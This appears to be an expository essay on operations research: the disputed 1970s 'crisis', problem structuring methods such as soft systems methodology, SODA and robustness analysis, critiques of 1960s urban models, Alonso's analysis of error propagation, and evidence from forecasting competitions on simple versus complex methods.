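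Pidd points out that the last finding was almost inevitable, because a survey that lets people define their own subject will find variety. The finding about techniques is harder to dismiss, and it counts against equating OR with optimisation. It is less clear that it supports Ackoff, who had accused the profession of being obsessed with mathematics, because the British practitioners in the survey hardly used any. His charge may have been fair to academics but not to these practitioners.

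The Coal Board's returns on a small share of its tasks suggest that a rarely used technique can still be valuable. The survey's findings fit two explanations for why practitioners avoided optimisation. It may not have suited their problems, as Ackoff would say, or the solvers of 1985 may have been unable to handle those problems, as the weak-tools explanation implies.

The Commission also described three possible futures for OR. It might be absorbed into marketing, finance and other departments under different names. It might claim a fixed territory of its own. Or it might keep changing as its practitioners took on new work. The Commission thought the third most likely, and expected the balance between in-house groups and outside consultants to stay the same.

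That forecast soon failed. Privatisation broke up the large groups in coal, steel and energy, and many companies closed their central teams. A later study for the OR Society found that large groups were thriving in government, but that competitive pressure and privatisation had closed many elsewhere. Pidd judged in 2001 that absorption came closest to what had happened. *Changing the Future of Operations Research* had warned Americans of the same outcome in 1979. Membership of the British and American societies had hardly grown in twenty years, although employers wanted people with OR skills more than ever.

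### Was there a crisis?

Historians disagree about the significance of these attacks. Maurice Kirby, in *Paradigm Change in Operations Research* (2007), describes a "crisis of confidence" in Britain from the 1970s onwards. He attributes it partly to the end of the long post-war boom, after which companies shrank or abolished their OR groups, and partly to unease about how mathematical academic OR had become. British researchers responded by rethinking their methods and asking whom they should serve. Most Americans reacted much less strongly, and Kirby looks for the reasons in politics and economics as well as ideas.

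When Ackoff spoke in York, he became a famous ally of people in Britain who were already working on alternatives to optimisation. The OR Society and the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations had set up a joint institute to bring OR and social science together. In 1969 John Friend and Neil Jessop had published a study of decision-making in a large British city, in which they concluded that councillors and officials needed help managing uncertainty more than they needed optimal answers.

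Bouyssou argues that OR had no golden age and therefore no real crisis after it. He accepts that French companies and consultancies closed many OR groups in the 1970s, but argues that the field was weaker in the 1950s and 1960s than its later historians supposed. French universities taught it mostly in optional courses and seminars that led to no degree. At SEMA, the consultancy that became the emblem of French OR, the 1960 organisation chart shows OR as one of three sections in the applied mathematics department. The rest of the firm worked on economics, opinion surveys and market research.

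In his account, the period did have enthusiasm. Managers and OR specialists had often been students together, and work arrived without being sold. SEMA made no real effort to find clients before 1968 and even turned down the less interesting jobs. When the enthusiasm faded, demand returned to normal, and people who remembered the brief boom saw this as a collapse.

SEMA's history, as Bouyssou tells it, fits poorly with his preferred explanation that OR's tools were too weak. SEMA set up a computing company in 1963 and acquired a powerful machine. It soon worried mainly about keeping the machine busy, so it moved towards routine business computing, and its OR work had almost disappeared by 1975. More computing power did not save OR there and may have drawn the firm away from it. However, computing power is not the same as good algorithms, which came later.

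Kirby and Bouyssou contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Kirby writes mainly about what British practitioners and academics felt and did, and people can lose confidence after a boom that was partly an illusion. Bouyssou writes mainly about France and thinks Britain was very different, because its OR society was by far the largest in the world for the size of the country and came through the 1970s without great damage.

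Their disagreement matters to the case against optimisation because Ackoff treated the decline of OR as evidence that its methods were wrong. Kirby attributes to recession some of the damage that Ackoff blamed on mathematics, while Bouyssou sees much of the fall as a return from an inflated peak. Neither account shows that Ackoff's premises are false, but both make the closure of OR groups a poor argument for them. Better evidence would come from what those groups did and whether it worked, but Bouyssou remarks that this history is still largely unwritten because companies have rarely published their real applications.

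## How problem structuring methods work

The problem structuring methods that British researchers developed in these years use different procedures but share an outlook. In *Rational Analysis for a Problematic World* (1989), Rosenhead described this outlook by contrasting it with the dominant way of doing OR on six points.

| | Dominant way | Alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals | One objective to optimise, with any other goals converted to the same scale | Options that are acceptable on each dimension separately, with no conversion |
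| Data | Heavy demands, so figures are often missing, distorted or not believed | Lighter demands, because people combine figures with judgement |
| Conflict | A technical study that takes agreement for granted | Simple, open models that make clear what people disagree about |
| People | Passive objects of the analysis | Active participants in the decision |
| Authority | One decision maker, whose orders pass down a hierarchy | Planning that starts from the bottom |
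| The future | Predict it, and settle later decisions now | Accept uncertainty and keep options open |

The left-hand column is a critic's description of hard OR, and some practitioners would say it does not fit their work. Tomlinson's group at the Coal Board spent most of its time helping managers understand their situation, and Brown and Rosenthal look for plans that work acceptably in several possible futures. But the two columns do describe different ways of handling goals and data when reaching a decision.

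### Separate dimensions instead of one optimum

Suppose the workshop's owner wants profit, the staff want shorter hours and the neighbours want less noise. Quieter saws would cost 300 a week. Cutting weekly labour from 100 hours to 90 would also cost 300, since each hour is worth 30.

| Option | Weekly profit | Hours worked | Noise at the nearest house (decibels) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present saws, present hours | 4,500 | 100 | 68 |
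| Quieter saws, present hours | 4,200 | 100 | 58 |
| Present saws, shorter hours | 4,200 | 90 | 68 |
| Quieter saws, shorter hours | 3,900 | 90 | 58 |

To find the best option, an analyst has to put all three goals on one scale. The saws are worth buying if the quiet is worth more than 300 a week, and the shorter week is worth having if the free time is worth more than 300. The owner, the staff and the neighbours would probably put different prices on the quiet and the free time.

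Under Rosenhead's alternative, each party states what it can accept. The owner wants at least 3,800, the staff at most 92 hours and the neighbours at most 60 decibels. Only the last option meets all three limits, and nobody has had to put a price on a quiet evening. This takes three limits instead of two prices, but each party can set its own limit, whereas all of them would have to agree on the prices.

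The limits may also be incompatible. If the owner insisted on 4,000, no option would pass, and the parties would have to bargain over who gives way, which is itself a trade-off. An acceptable plan can also be worse than another available plan. Second-hand saws that cost 350 a week and make 60 decibels of noise would pass every test, with a profit of 3,850 and the shorter hours. The new saws are better for the owner and the neighbours and no worse for the staff. A group that took the first acceptable plan might miss this, but comparing the options side by side would reveal it without any prices.

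### Judgement in place of data

The figure of 300 for the quieter saws may be only a guess. If the foreman is confident that they would cost between 200 and 350, the plan with quieter saws and shorter hours would earn between 3,850 and 4,000. Even 3,850 is above the owner's minimum, so the group needs no better figure. Someone who valued the quiet at 300 a week and wanted the best plan would have to get a quotation, because the saws could cost more or less than that. The neighbours could listen to the new saws for an afternoon instead of hiring someone to measure decibels.

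This saving depends on the owner's minimum. If it were 3,900, the group would need the quotation as well. The foreman may also be confident but wrong, and the procedure has no step that would catch the error. The decision analyst Lawrence Phillips offered a related rule in 1984. As Lane and Rosenhead summarise it, a model for helping managers to agree should be no more detailed than the decision requires.

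Calculation can still follow judgement. *What's the Problem?*, Rosenhead's later introduction to problem structuring methods, describes two possible results. People may end up with a well-defined project for traditional OR, or they may understand the situation well enough to agree on what to do without one.

### Soft systems methodology

In *Soft Systems Methodology*, Checkland and Poulter (2010) give an example, with some invented details, that can serve for all the methods below. A new head teacher has inherited an overspent budget and must decide about school meals. The county's catering company provides them under a contract renewed each year. One of its staff is leaving to start her own firm and says she could provide them for less. Parents want more nutritious food at no extra cost, and pupils want burgers and chips. The chairman of the governors, who runs a catering company, thinks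 the school should provide the meals and make a profit.

The participants start by drawing a rich picture, an informal sketch of the people, their relationships and their complaints. They show it to the people involved and ask what is wrong or missing. Meanwhile, the person leading the study keeps notes on who asked for it, who has a stake in it, how people expect each other to behave, and who has power.

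Next, they write root definitions, which are sentences that each describe a purposeful activity from one point of view, in the form "do P, by Q, in order to help achieve R". The head might recognise "a system to supply lunches, by hiring the cheapest reliable caterer, in order to help balance the budget". Parents might prefer "a system to improve what pupils eat, by serving nutritious lunches they like, in order to keep them healthy". A checklist with the mnemonic CATWOE helps to spell out what each definition takes for granted.

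| | Lunch as a cost | Lunch as part of growing up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers (who gains or loses) | everyone who depends on the school's budget | pupils |
| Actors (who does it) | a contractor's cooks | cooks, teachers and pupils |
| Transformation (what changes) | a need for lunches becomes a need met cheaply | pupils who eat badly become pupils who eat well |
| Worldview | a school should not overspend on lunch | a school is responsible for what its pupils eat |
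| Owners (who could stop it) | the governors | the governors |
| Environment (what it takes as given) | the law, the kitchen, pupils' tastes | the law, the kitchen, the price parents will pay |

Pupils' tastes are a fixed constraint in the first column, while the second is about changing what they eat. People could argue over menus for a long time before noticing this difference.

The group builds an activity model from each definition, usually with five to nine activities joined by arrows that show which depends on which. For the parents' definition, the activities might be finding out what pupils eat, agreeing a standard of nutrition, finding out what meals may cost, devising menus, trying them on pupils, choosing a caterer and serving the food. Devising the menus depends on having a standard and a cost limit. The group also adds a way of monitoring the whole, which tests whether pupils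 eat better lunches, whether the school uses as little money and time as it can, and whether pupils are healthier in the long run.

In the comparison stage, the group uses the model as a source of questions about the school, not as a description of it or a plan for it. For each activity in the model, they ask whether anyone at the school does it, who does it and how, and how else the school could do it. They may discover that nobody has ever tried a new menu on the pupils. According to Checkland and Poulter, groups find the questions about measuring performance the hardest to answer.

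The discussion is meant to end in an accommodation, which falls short of consensus but gives people with different views a version of the situation they can all live with. Checkland and Poulter give the example of Britain's coal strikes in the 1970s, when striking miners still went down every pit each day to keep the pumps running. The union and the Coal Board disagreed about pay, but neither would let the mines flood. At the school, the parties might accept another year with the county company if it tries two new dishes a week at the old price.

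In one real case, the publishers and printers at a company that did both jobs for its magazines had very different cultures and often quarrelled about where to print. The printers saw themselves as jobbing printers and treated the company's own titles like a competitor's. The facilitators hung activity models on the walls for participants to refer to during the discussion. Merging the two operations was not an option. The participants settled on a new central unit with part-time members from both sides, and the board approved it. The chief executive hoped that working together would improve relations, but Checkland and Poulter give no evidence on whether the quarrels stopped.

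### Strategic options development and analysis

In Colin Eden's method, SODA, an analyst first interviews each participant and draws a cognitive map, a network of that person's ideas about the situation. Each idea has two contrasting poles, such as "pupils eat at school rather than at the chip shop". An arrow means the person thinks one idea leads to another, and a minus sign on the arrow means the first pole of one idea leads to the second pole of the next.

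Suppose four interviews at the school produce these links:

- The head thinks that a deficit forces the caterer to use cheaper ingredients.
- The cook thinks that cheaper ingredients make the food duller.
- The pupils think that duller food sends more of them to the chip shop.
- The caterer thinks that when pupils go to the chip shop, takings fall and the deficit grows.

The analyst merges the four maps by joining ideas that mean the same thing. The four links now form a circle in which each round of savings leads to the next deficit. Each participant's map showed only part of the circle.

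The group then works on the merged map in a workshop, often on a screen. They change the wording, challenge links and negotiate which issues matter most, until they have a set of actions they are willing to carry out. Lane notes that the method gives equal weight to what people discuss and how they discuss it. *Reaching the Problems that Traditional OR/MS Methods Cannot Reach* (Mingers, 2008) describes a version in which the group later monitors progress and learns from it.

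Because the arrows have no numbers on them, the map can suggest that saving on ingredients will backfire, but not whether the school will lose ten customers or two hundred. If the decision depends on that, someone has to count the pupils in the queue. The links are also beliefs, so a circle made by merging four mistaken beliefs will be mistaken too.

### The strategic choice approach

John Friend and his colleagues developed the strategic choice approach for town planners and councils, who often have to make one decision before they know the outcome of several others. Mingers describes four modes of work in this approach.

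In the shaping mode, participants list their decision areas and pick a few closely connected ones to focus on. The school might choose three: who cooks (the county company, the new firm or the school itself), the menu (the present one or a healthier one), and the length of the commitment (one year or five). Participants need to pick only a few because eight areas with three options each would give 6,561 combinations.

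In the designing mode, the group looks for pairs of options that cannot go together. The county company signs only for a year at a time, and one year is too short for the school to recover the cost of equipping a kitchen. Ruling out these two pairs leaves eight of the twelve combinations, which the group calls decision schemes.

In the comparing mode, they choose criteria such as cost, nutrition and disruption, and compare the schemes in pairs. For each criterion they mark which scheme has the advantage, how large it is on a verbal scale from "negligible" to "extreme", and how unsure they are. They may judge the new firm slightly cheaper than the county company but be very unsure, because the new firm has never cooked for a school.

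Lane explains that the method distinguishes uncertainties by what would reduce them. Doubts about facts, such as whether pupils will buy healthier food, call for analysis. If the governors do not know how much nutrition matters to them compared with money, they need to clarify their objectives. If the decision depends on what the county will do next year, someone should talk to the county.

In the choosing mode, participants agree on a commitment package, which separates what they will do now from what they will leave until they know more.

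| Part of the package | At the school |
| --- | --- |
| Act now | renew the county contract for one year |
| Find out | serve the healthier menu for two weeks and count the customers; ask the new firm for a detailed price |
| Decide later | choose next year's caterer and menu by Easter |
| Contingency plan | if the county company withdraws, offer the new firm a one-year contract |

Deferring a decision is useful only if the group will learn something in the meantime. For example, if the governors postpone a decision until Easter and nobody counts the customers before then, they will have the same argument again.

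### Robustness analysis

Rosenhead's own method, robustness analysis, gives a way of choosing the first step when people cannot predict where they will want to end up. Participants list the end states they would find acceptable, and then the first steps open to them now. They score each step by the share of acceptable end states that it keeps within reach:

robustness of a step = acceptable end states still reachable after it ÷ all acceptable end states

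Suppose the school lists ten acceptable arrangements for five years' time. The new firm does the cooking in four of them, the school in two, and the county company or another contractor in the other four. Renewing the county contract for a year rules out three of the new firm's four, because those three depend on the firm having the school as a customer from the start.

| First step | Acceptable end states kept open | Robustness |
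| --- | --- | --- |
| Renew the county contract for one year | 7 | 0.7 |
| Sign with the new firm for five years | 4 | 0.4 |
| Equip the school's own kitchen | 2 | 0.2 |

Renewal is the most robust step, even though the group has not decided which of the ten arrangements is best. The method applies satisficing to the end states, which need only be acceptable. Robust optimisation instead looks for a single plan that works for all values of the uncertain numbers within a range.

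A step that keeps good outcomes open may also keep bad ones open. Lane and Rosenhead explain that the method also rates steps by how well they exclude damaging futures. If the group lists five unacceptable end states and renewal leaves four of them reachable, renewal's share of bad outcomes is 0.8. The five-year contract might leave only one reachable, a share of 0.2. Rosenhead called this share of bad outcomes debility. The participants have to judge for themselves how much extra danger the extra flexibility is worth.

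The score also depends on how people list the end states. If they split each of the two arrangements with the school's own kitchen into four versions with different menus, there are 16 end states instead of ten. Equipping the kitchen then keeps eight of them open, for a score of 0.5, while the five-year contract falls to 0.25. This reverses the ranking of the two steps, although nothing at the school has changed. Counting end states treats them as equally important, and the score equals the chance of keeping the best one only if each is equally likely to prove the best. The score is therefore safer for starting a discussion than for settling it.

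### The Salford children's services project

In 1997 the Salford and Trafford Health Authority, in Manchester, wanted to integrate its children's services more closely. It produced several consultation documents with its partners, and Salford Community Trust, one of the organisations involved, became the coordinator. According to Mingers, the Trust's project had to build on an existing working group and produce a "service specification" that would put the Authority's proposals into practice.

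This was harder than it sounded, because the people involved had not agreed what a service specification was or which services the project covered. Many of the requirements were also ambiguous. Several agencies worked on children's welfare, and they disagreed about the future of the services and about how to run the project. Local and national politics complicated matters further. An analyst with an optimisation model would have had no agreed list of services to choose among, no clear constraints and no common objective.

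Mingers takes the case from *Process and content* (Checkland and Winter, 2006), which distinguishes two uses of soft systems methodology. People can apply it to the content of a situation, here children's services, or to the process of dealing with that situation. Checkland and Winter point out that people carrying out a study also face the problem of how to do it. In this National Health Service (NHS) work, they concentrated on the process.

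The formula for root definitions helps to show why that made sense. The remit included what to do (P), which was to produce a service specification, and why (R), which was to put the Authority's proposals into practice. Apart from the instruction to build on the working group, it didn't include how to do it (Q). A model of the project would have to include activities such as agreeing what a specification contains, deciding which services belong in it and finding out what each agency wants.

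Checkland and Poulter describe a similar start to a study of personal taxation in Britain. A team of civil servants and outside consultants treated their terms of reference as a root definition and built a model of "a system to do the study". They used the model to make sense of events as the work went on rather than as a timetable. Checkland and Poulter report that this mixed team had no trouble communicating.

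The soft systems work on the NHS project produced a defined process for thinking through the service specification, which NHS professionals would then follow themselves. This fits Checkland and Poulter's advice that facilitators should hand the approach over to the people in the situation. The process gave the professionals a task they could start on, but that is a modest result. It does not show that the agencies settled their differences or that children received better care. One of the two people who reported the case had also invented the method.

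### Organised common sense

One objection to problem structuring methods is that a good chair already lets everyone speak, asks what they are trying to achieve and looks for a compromise, without needing a named method or diagrams. Mingers considers a version of this objection, that experienced modellers deal with the human side of a problem anyway. He cites Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst who worked for a gas company in British Columbia. Keeney used discussions and workshops to draw out the objectives of the people concerned, separated means from ends, and asked how they would trade one objective against another.

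Mingers welcomes such work and argues that anyone who has to do it should want tools designed for it. In his view, the one remaining difference is that decision analysts ultimately aim to express everything in numbers, while users of soft methods are content to leave some judgements in words.

His reply shows that the work is necessary, but not that these tools do it better than a good chairperson. Cases where people had common sense and did not use it are more persuasive. Checkland and Poulter worked with a chemical company that treated every start-up of a new plant as if it were its first. Each start-up did have unique features, and most had gone badly. Nobody had written down a general model of how to start up a plant. A simple, commonsense one, compared with the stories of past delays, gave the company something to plan from and improve.

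Checkland and Poulter also accept that the result of any study depends on the people, the situation and the method, and that their effects are hard to separate. A workshop's success therefore cannot show whether the method helped or whether a capable group would have managed without it.

A referee reviewing a paper by Mingers for an American journal in 1998 wrote that, in the referee's experience, soft methods only hid the investigator's own prejudices and encouraged consultants to ask clients, "What would you like the answer to be?" Mingers answers that the methods bring out the participants' preconceptions, not the investigator's. This is only partly convincing, because the investigator may still choose whom to interview, decide which ideas on two maps mean the same thing, and word the root definitions.

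As a safeguard, Checkland and Poulter ask researchers to declare their framework in advance, so that outsiders can trace how the researchers reached their conclusions. They admit that this is a weaker test than repeating an experiment. A critic who read the investigator's records could find a prejudice in the study, provided the records were good.

### Unequal power

A workshop can include both the chairman of the governors and the school cook, but it cannot give them equal influence. The chairman may have a say in the head's future, the cook may fear for her job, and the pupils may not be in the room. The accommodation the participants reach could be whatever the chairman will tolerate. Lane and Rosenhead listed unequal power and limited democratic access among the field's main concerns in 1994.

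Soft systems methodology includes a study of power. The person leading it asks what gives people influence in that setting, how they get it and how they protect it. In one consultancy, a manager ended an argument by telling a colleague, "you're NKT; I'm KT". The letters stood for "never knew Tom" and "knew Tom". Tom was the firm's charismatic founder, who had died. The facilitators concluded that changes were likely to be feasible only if those who had known Tom supported them.

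That was probably good advice for anyone who wanted a change to go through, but accepting it means granting much of the objection. If a change must be culturally feasible, the people who dominate the culture can veto it. Lane and Rosenhead mention critics who accused the methodology of cultural conservatism, and they judge that its later attention to culture and politics only partly answered the charge.

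Other replies concern who takes part and how. Checkland and Poulter want the practitioner to list everyone who might care about the outcome. They contrast this with a RAND manager's statement that analysts serve a decision-taker who legitimately holds power. In SODA, people are interviewed separately, so the cook can describe the food without the chairman listening. A weaker group can also use a method on its own, as did a group of women who wanted a better maternity hospital.

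Werner Ulrich's critical systems heuristics addresses power most directly. It consists of twelve questions about whose interests a plan serves, who controls it, whose expertise counts and what makes it legitimate. Analysts put these questions to the people affected as well as to the planners. At the school, asking them would soon bring the chairman's catering company into the discussion. Lane remarks that the method offers little guidance on how to bring about change once people have the answers.

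Facilitators disagree about how much they should intervene. Phillips and a co-author argued in 1993 that a facilitator should manage the group but contribute nothing to the content of its task. Such a facilitator can make sure the cook gets a turn to speak, but cannot say that the chairman's profit forecast looks optimistic.

Optimisation does not protect people with little power either, but the cook's union could at least dispute a figure in a published model. When the cook decides it is wiser to keep quiet in a workshop, there is no figure to dispute.

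## Whether more data makes a model better

People can dispute the figures in a published model unless there are too many to check. American planners met this problem in the 1960s, when they began to build computer models of whole cities. The models were meant to predict where people would live and work, so that engineers could decide where to put roads.

Alonso (1967), in *The Quality of Data and the Choice and Design of Predictive Models*, gives a typical example in which planners base each prediction on the earlier ones. They first predict how many jobs there will be in industries that sell outside the region, then the population those jobs support, then the jobs in shops and services, and then the population those support. Next they predict where all these jobs and people will be. Finally, they predict journeys and subtract the existing road capacity to find out how much to build.

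### The urban models of the 1960s

In "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" (1973), the American planner Douglass Lee listed seven faults in such models. He concluded that they had achieved none of the goals their builders had promised, and that there was little reason to expect better.

| Lee's name for the fault | What he objected to |
| --- | --- |
| Hypercomprehensiveness | The models tried to reproduce too much of the city at once and to serve too many purposes |
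| Grossness | Their results were still too coarse to help with most actual decisions |
| Hungriness | They needed enormous amounts of data |
| Wrongheadedness | The equations did not behave in the way the builders said they did |
| Complicatedness | So many parts affected each other that nobody could trace where a result came from |
| Mechanicalness | The computing procedures added errors and restrictions of their own |
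| Expensiveness | They cost a great deal for what they produced |

The need for large amounts of data, which Rosenhead later criticised in conventional OR generally, makes some of the other faults hard to fix. Suppose a city has 100 districts and a survey of 20,000 commuters. There are 10,000 possible pairs of home and workplace districts, so the survey has an average of two commuters per pair. To make the results less coarse, the planners divide the city into 200 districts. There are now 40,000 pairs, and the survey has an average of one commuter for every two pairs.

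One of the best-known failures was in San Francisco, where the consultants Arthur D. Little built a simulation of the city's housing market for a federally supported renewal programme. The firm's *Data abstracts, San Francisco community renewal program* (1963) alone runs to 393 pages. Yet the model described in *A Simulation Model for Renewal Programming* left out transport, and so ignored how far people would live from their work. The city's planners did not get a tool they could use for decisions.

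In *Evaluation and Innovation in Urban Research* (1970), Garry Brewer studied two attempts to build simulations for policymakers and found salesmanship as well as technical and theoretical weaknesses. He later wrote a book about the San Francisco model and a similar one for Pittsburgh, and DeLeon called its criticism incisive in *Problems in Urban Modeling* (1973). Leading studies of land use and transport had cost several million dollars, and Alonso thought that after spending so much, the people responsible could not risk saying that the experiment had not worked.

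Complaints of this kind extended beyond cities. Orchard-Hays, in *On Complaints About Applying Models Effectively*, mentions surveys in which American government sponsors said they could not properly use the large models they had paid for.

Lee proposed asking what each model was for. He believed there was always either a cheaper way to get the same information or a more useful question to ask. In 1994 he still found the models theoretically weak. Batty (1994), in *A Chronicle of Scientific Planning*, replied for the modellers that their work was still the best example of how a science of planning might develop, though he too saw an urgent need for new theories and models.

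Miller (2018) argues in *Integrated urban modeling* that, contrary to Lee's view, better computers, digital maps and databases have made it practical to build and run these models. A 2013 review counted about 200 of them over forty years, with 20 to 40 in active use. Miller also argues that planners who ignore the effect of a new railway on land values and building are in practice assuming that there is none. He believes this has led North American cities to invest too little in public transport and too much in highways.

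Even so, Miller describes the field as "in the doldrums". The models often have many hundreds of parameters, and their builders have seldom been able to test them on data other than those used to build them. Some cities have adopted models while others have abandoned theirs, so the number in use has grown little. But Miller also blames a shortage of money, the separation of planning and transport departments, and planners' distrust of formal models. Low use is therefore weak evidence that the models used too much data.

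### How errors pass through a model

Alonso's argument is more precise than Lee's. Specification error comes from the form of the model, as when it leaves out a variable or treats a curve as a straight line. Measurement error comes from the input data. Adding detail to a model reduces specification error but gives measurement error more ways to affect the result. Alonso made the case again in a 1968 article, "Predicting Best with Imperfect Data".

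Suppose an analyst calculates z = f(x₁, …, xₙ), and each input xᵢ has a typical error eᵢ (its standard deviation). The typical error in z follows from:

e_z² = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² eᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(∂f/∂xⱼ) eᵢ eⱼ rᵢⱼ

Here ∂f/∂xᵢ is how much z changes when xᵢ rises by one unit, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors in xᵢ and xⱼ. The formula is exact for sums and differences and approximate for most other calculations. If the errors are independent, every rᵢⱼ is zero and only the first sum remains.

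The formula becomes simpler when the inputs multiply. If z = x₁x₂x₃, then ∂z/∂x₁ = z/x₁, so the first input contributes (z e₁/x₁)² to the squared error in z. Dividing by z² shows that the squared percentage error in z is the sum of the squared percentage errors in the inputs. For example, a suburb might have 10,000 households that each make four journeys a day, half of them by car. If each of the three figures has an independent error of 10 per cent, the forecast of 20,000 car journeys has an error of √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 17 per cent. To forecast traffic on one road at rush hour, the planners also need the share of journeys at that hour and the share that use the road. If these two figures also have independent errors of 10 per cent, the forecast error rises to about 22 per cent.

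Subtraction can increase the relative error much more. Suppose the forecast demand for a road is 100, give or take 10, and its present capacity is 90, give or take 9. The shortage is 10, with an error of √(10² + 9²), or about 13. Each input is accurate to within about 10 per cent, but the planners cannot tell whether they need a wider road.

Alonso forecast the growth of a population that was 100 in the 1950 census and 105 in the 1960 census, each with an error of 1. If the same rate of growth continues for two decades, the population in 1980 will be 105 × (105/100)² = 115.8, with an error of about 4. He put this error at 38 per cent of the predicted increase of 10.8. That figure is slightly too high, because the 1960 census figure affects both the forecast and the starting point. Allowing for this reduces the error to about 30 per cent, which is still large given how accurate both censuses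 were.

His rules for model builders were to add where possible, multiply or divide otherwise, and avoid differences, powers and long chains of predictions. He also told them to avoid correlated variables, but this advice is too general. If the errors in demand and capacity had a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because both came from the same faulty traffic counters, the error in the shortage would fall from 13 to about 4. The second sum in the formula is negative here because demand raises the shortage and capacity lowers it.

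A model can be inaccurate and still rank plans correctly. One that overestimates all traffic by 10 per cent gives the wrong figure for each of two road layouts, but still shows correctly which has less traffic. Lindblom's officials could benefit in the same way, because they studied only the differences between similar policies. But a solver can make the effect of errors worse by picking plans that look good only because of those errors.

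### The best amount of detail

Alonso compared a crude model whose forecasts were typically wrong by 30 per cent with a perfectly specified one that multiplied five inputs. If each input has an error of 10 per cent, the five-input model is wrong by about 22 per cent, so it is better. In a country with poorer statistics, the crude model might be wrong by 40 per cent. But if the error in each input is 20 per cent there, the five-input model is wrong by about 45 per cent, so the crude one is better.

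Adding factors to a model reduces its specification error but increases its measurement error. Suppose a model with n factors has a specification error of 40/n per cent, so each extra factor reduces the error by less than the one before. The factors are multiplied together, and each has an independent measurement error of m per cent. The total error is then √((40/n)² + nm²) per cent.

| Factors in the model | Total error if m = 5 | Total error if m = 10 | Total error if m = 20 |
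| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40.3 | 41.2 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 21.2 | 24.5 | 34.6 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 21.9 | 37.1 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 22.4 | 41.2 |
| 5 | 13.7 | 23.7 | 45.4 |
| 6 | 13.9 | 25.4 | 49.4 |

The best model uses five of the six factors when the data are good, three when they are middling and two when they are poor. With poor data, a planner would do worse using all six factors than using only one. Alonso stressed that he did not know whether the urban models of his day had more factors than their data could support, and said that somebody ought to find out.

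The calculation assumes that analysts take every measurement at face value, but they can give less weight to unreliable ones. Suppose the number of journeys per household in a district typically differs from the city average by 30 per cent, and a small survey measures it in one district with an error of 40 per cent. The city average would be a better estimate than the survey, but combining them, with a weight of 36 per cent on the survey and 64 per cent on the average, would cut the error to 24 per cent. So even poor data can improve a model if the analysts know roughly how large the errors are. Alonso's warning still applies fully to analysts who do not know this, or who forget it.

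They can also pay for better data, and the formula shows where to spend the money. In one of his examples, z = xy + w, where x is 100 ± 10, y is 50 ± 5 and w is 200 ± 50. Reducing the error by one unit costs 5 dollars for x, 6 dollars for y and 2 cents for w. Reducing the error in z by one unit costs less than 9 cents through y, about 14 cents through x and about 28 cents through w. Improving w is the most expensive option, even though w has the largest percentage error and its error costs the least to reduce, because that error hardly affects z.

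He also suggested building several small models that together use all the data, and averaging their results. If eight inputs each have a 10 per cent error, a model that multiplies them all has an error of 28 per cent, even with no specification error. The average of four crude models, each with two of the inputs and a specification error of 40 per cent, has an error of only a little over 20 per cent. This holds only if the models' errors are independent, because averaging does not correct for something that all four leave out.

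### Bias and variance

Statisticians describe a similar trade-off for numbers that a model has to learn from past records. Even if every record is accurate, there may be too few of them. The expected squared error of a forecast is:

bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the true average and the model's average forecast if analysts could fit it to many samples of records. Variance is how much the forecasts would change from one sample to another. Noise is random variation that no model can predict. Adding detail to the model usually lowers bias and raises variance.

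For example, the manager of a shop that opens five days a week might want to forecast its Friday sales of one product. The shop sells 110 on an average Friday and 100 on an average day, and sales vary randomly around these levels with a standard deviation of 30. The manager does not know these figures and has to estimate the Friday level from the records. She can use the average of all days, which has a bias of 10, or the average of Fridays alone, which has no bias but uses only a fifth of the records.

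| Weeks of records | Typical error, average of all days | Typical error, average of Fridays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| 40 | 10.2 | 4.7 |

With four weeks of records she should ignore the day of the week, even though it matters, but with ten weeks or more she should use it. Now suppose that after 40 weeks a nearby office starts closing on Fridays, and the shop's Friday level drops to 90. The detailed method, which relies more on past records, is then wrong by about 21, while the crude one is wrong by about 10.

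A close fit to past data is weak evidence that a model will forecast well. Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, cite a 1983 study in which Peach and Webb built economic models from variables picked at random from a data bank. By the usual statistical measures, these models fitted the past about as well as models that economists had published.

### What happens in forecasting

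Forecasting is a good way to test these arguments because researchers can withhold the most recent data, forecast it and measure the errors. Green and Armstrong collected 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods from 32 papers. In 84 per cent of them, the simple method was about as accurate as the complex one or more accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods had 27 per cent more error on average.

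This supports Lee less strongly than it first seems to, because Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use the forecasts can understand it, however many variables it has. They mention a large company that had paid a high price for a model of how advertising affected its sales. That model counts as complex because none of the analysts interviewed could explain how it worked, even though the vendor ran courses on it.

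In one of their examples, more data even helped. Nine established models of American presidential elections used 27 different variables between them. A model that gave all 27 equal weight had 48 per cent less error than the typical original, and 29 per cent less than the best one. Equal weights are biased, since the variables cannot all matter equally, but they have little variance because nobody has to estimate them from a few dozen elections.

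Green and Armstrong call their assessments crude and do not claim to have found every study. But they repeatedly asked for evidence that complexity helps, and say they received none that met their definition.

Such evidence later came from the M competitions, a series of public forecasting contests that Spyros Makridakis and colleagues have organised since 1982.

| Competition and year of publication | Simple against complex methods |
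| --- | --- |
| M (1982) | The two simplest methods had 34 per cent less error than the more complex ones |
| M2 (1993) | Simple methods had 27 per cent less error |
| M3 (2000) | Simple methods had nearly 1 per cent less error |
| M4 (2020) | The best entry, a hybrid, had nearly 10 per cent less error than a combination of simple methods |
| M5 (2020) | The best entry had 22 per cent less error than the best simple benchmark |

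The figures for the first three contests come from Green and Armstrong, who suspect that the gap had closed by the third partly because contestants had learned to enter simple methods. INSEAD Knowledge likewise describes the fourth contest as the one where sophisticated methods gained a significant edge.

The fourth contest used 100,000 series of figures from many fields. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) reports that all six pure machine-learning entries did worse than a combination of three simple methods. According to *The M4 Competition*, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods, and the winner mixed statistics with machine learning. Alonso would have expected combinations to succeed, although he had not been able to give a concrete example of his averaging strategy.

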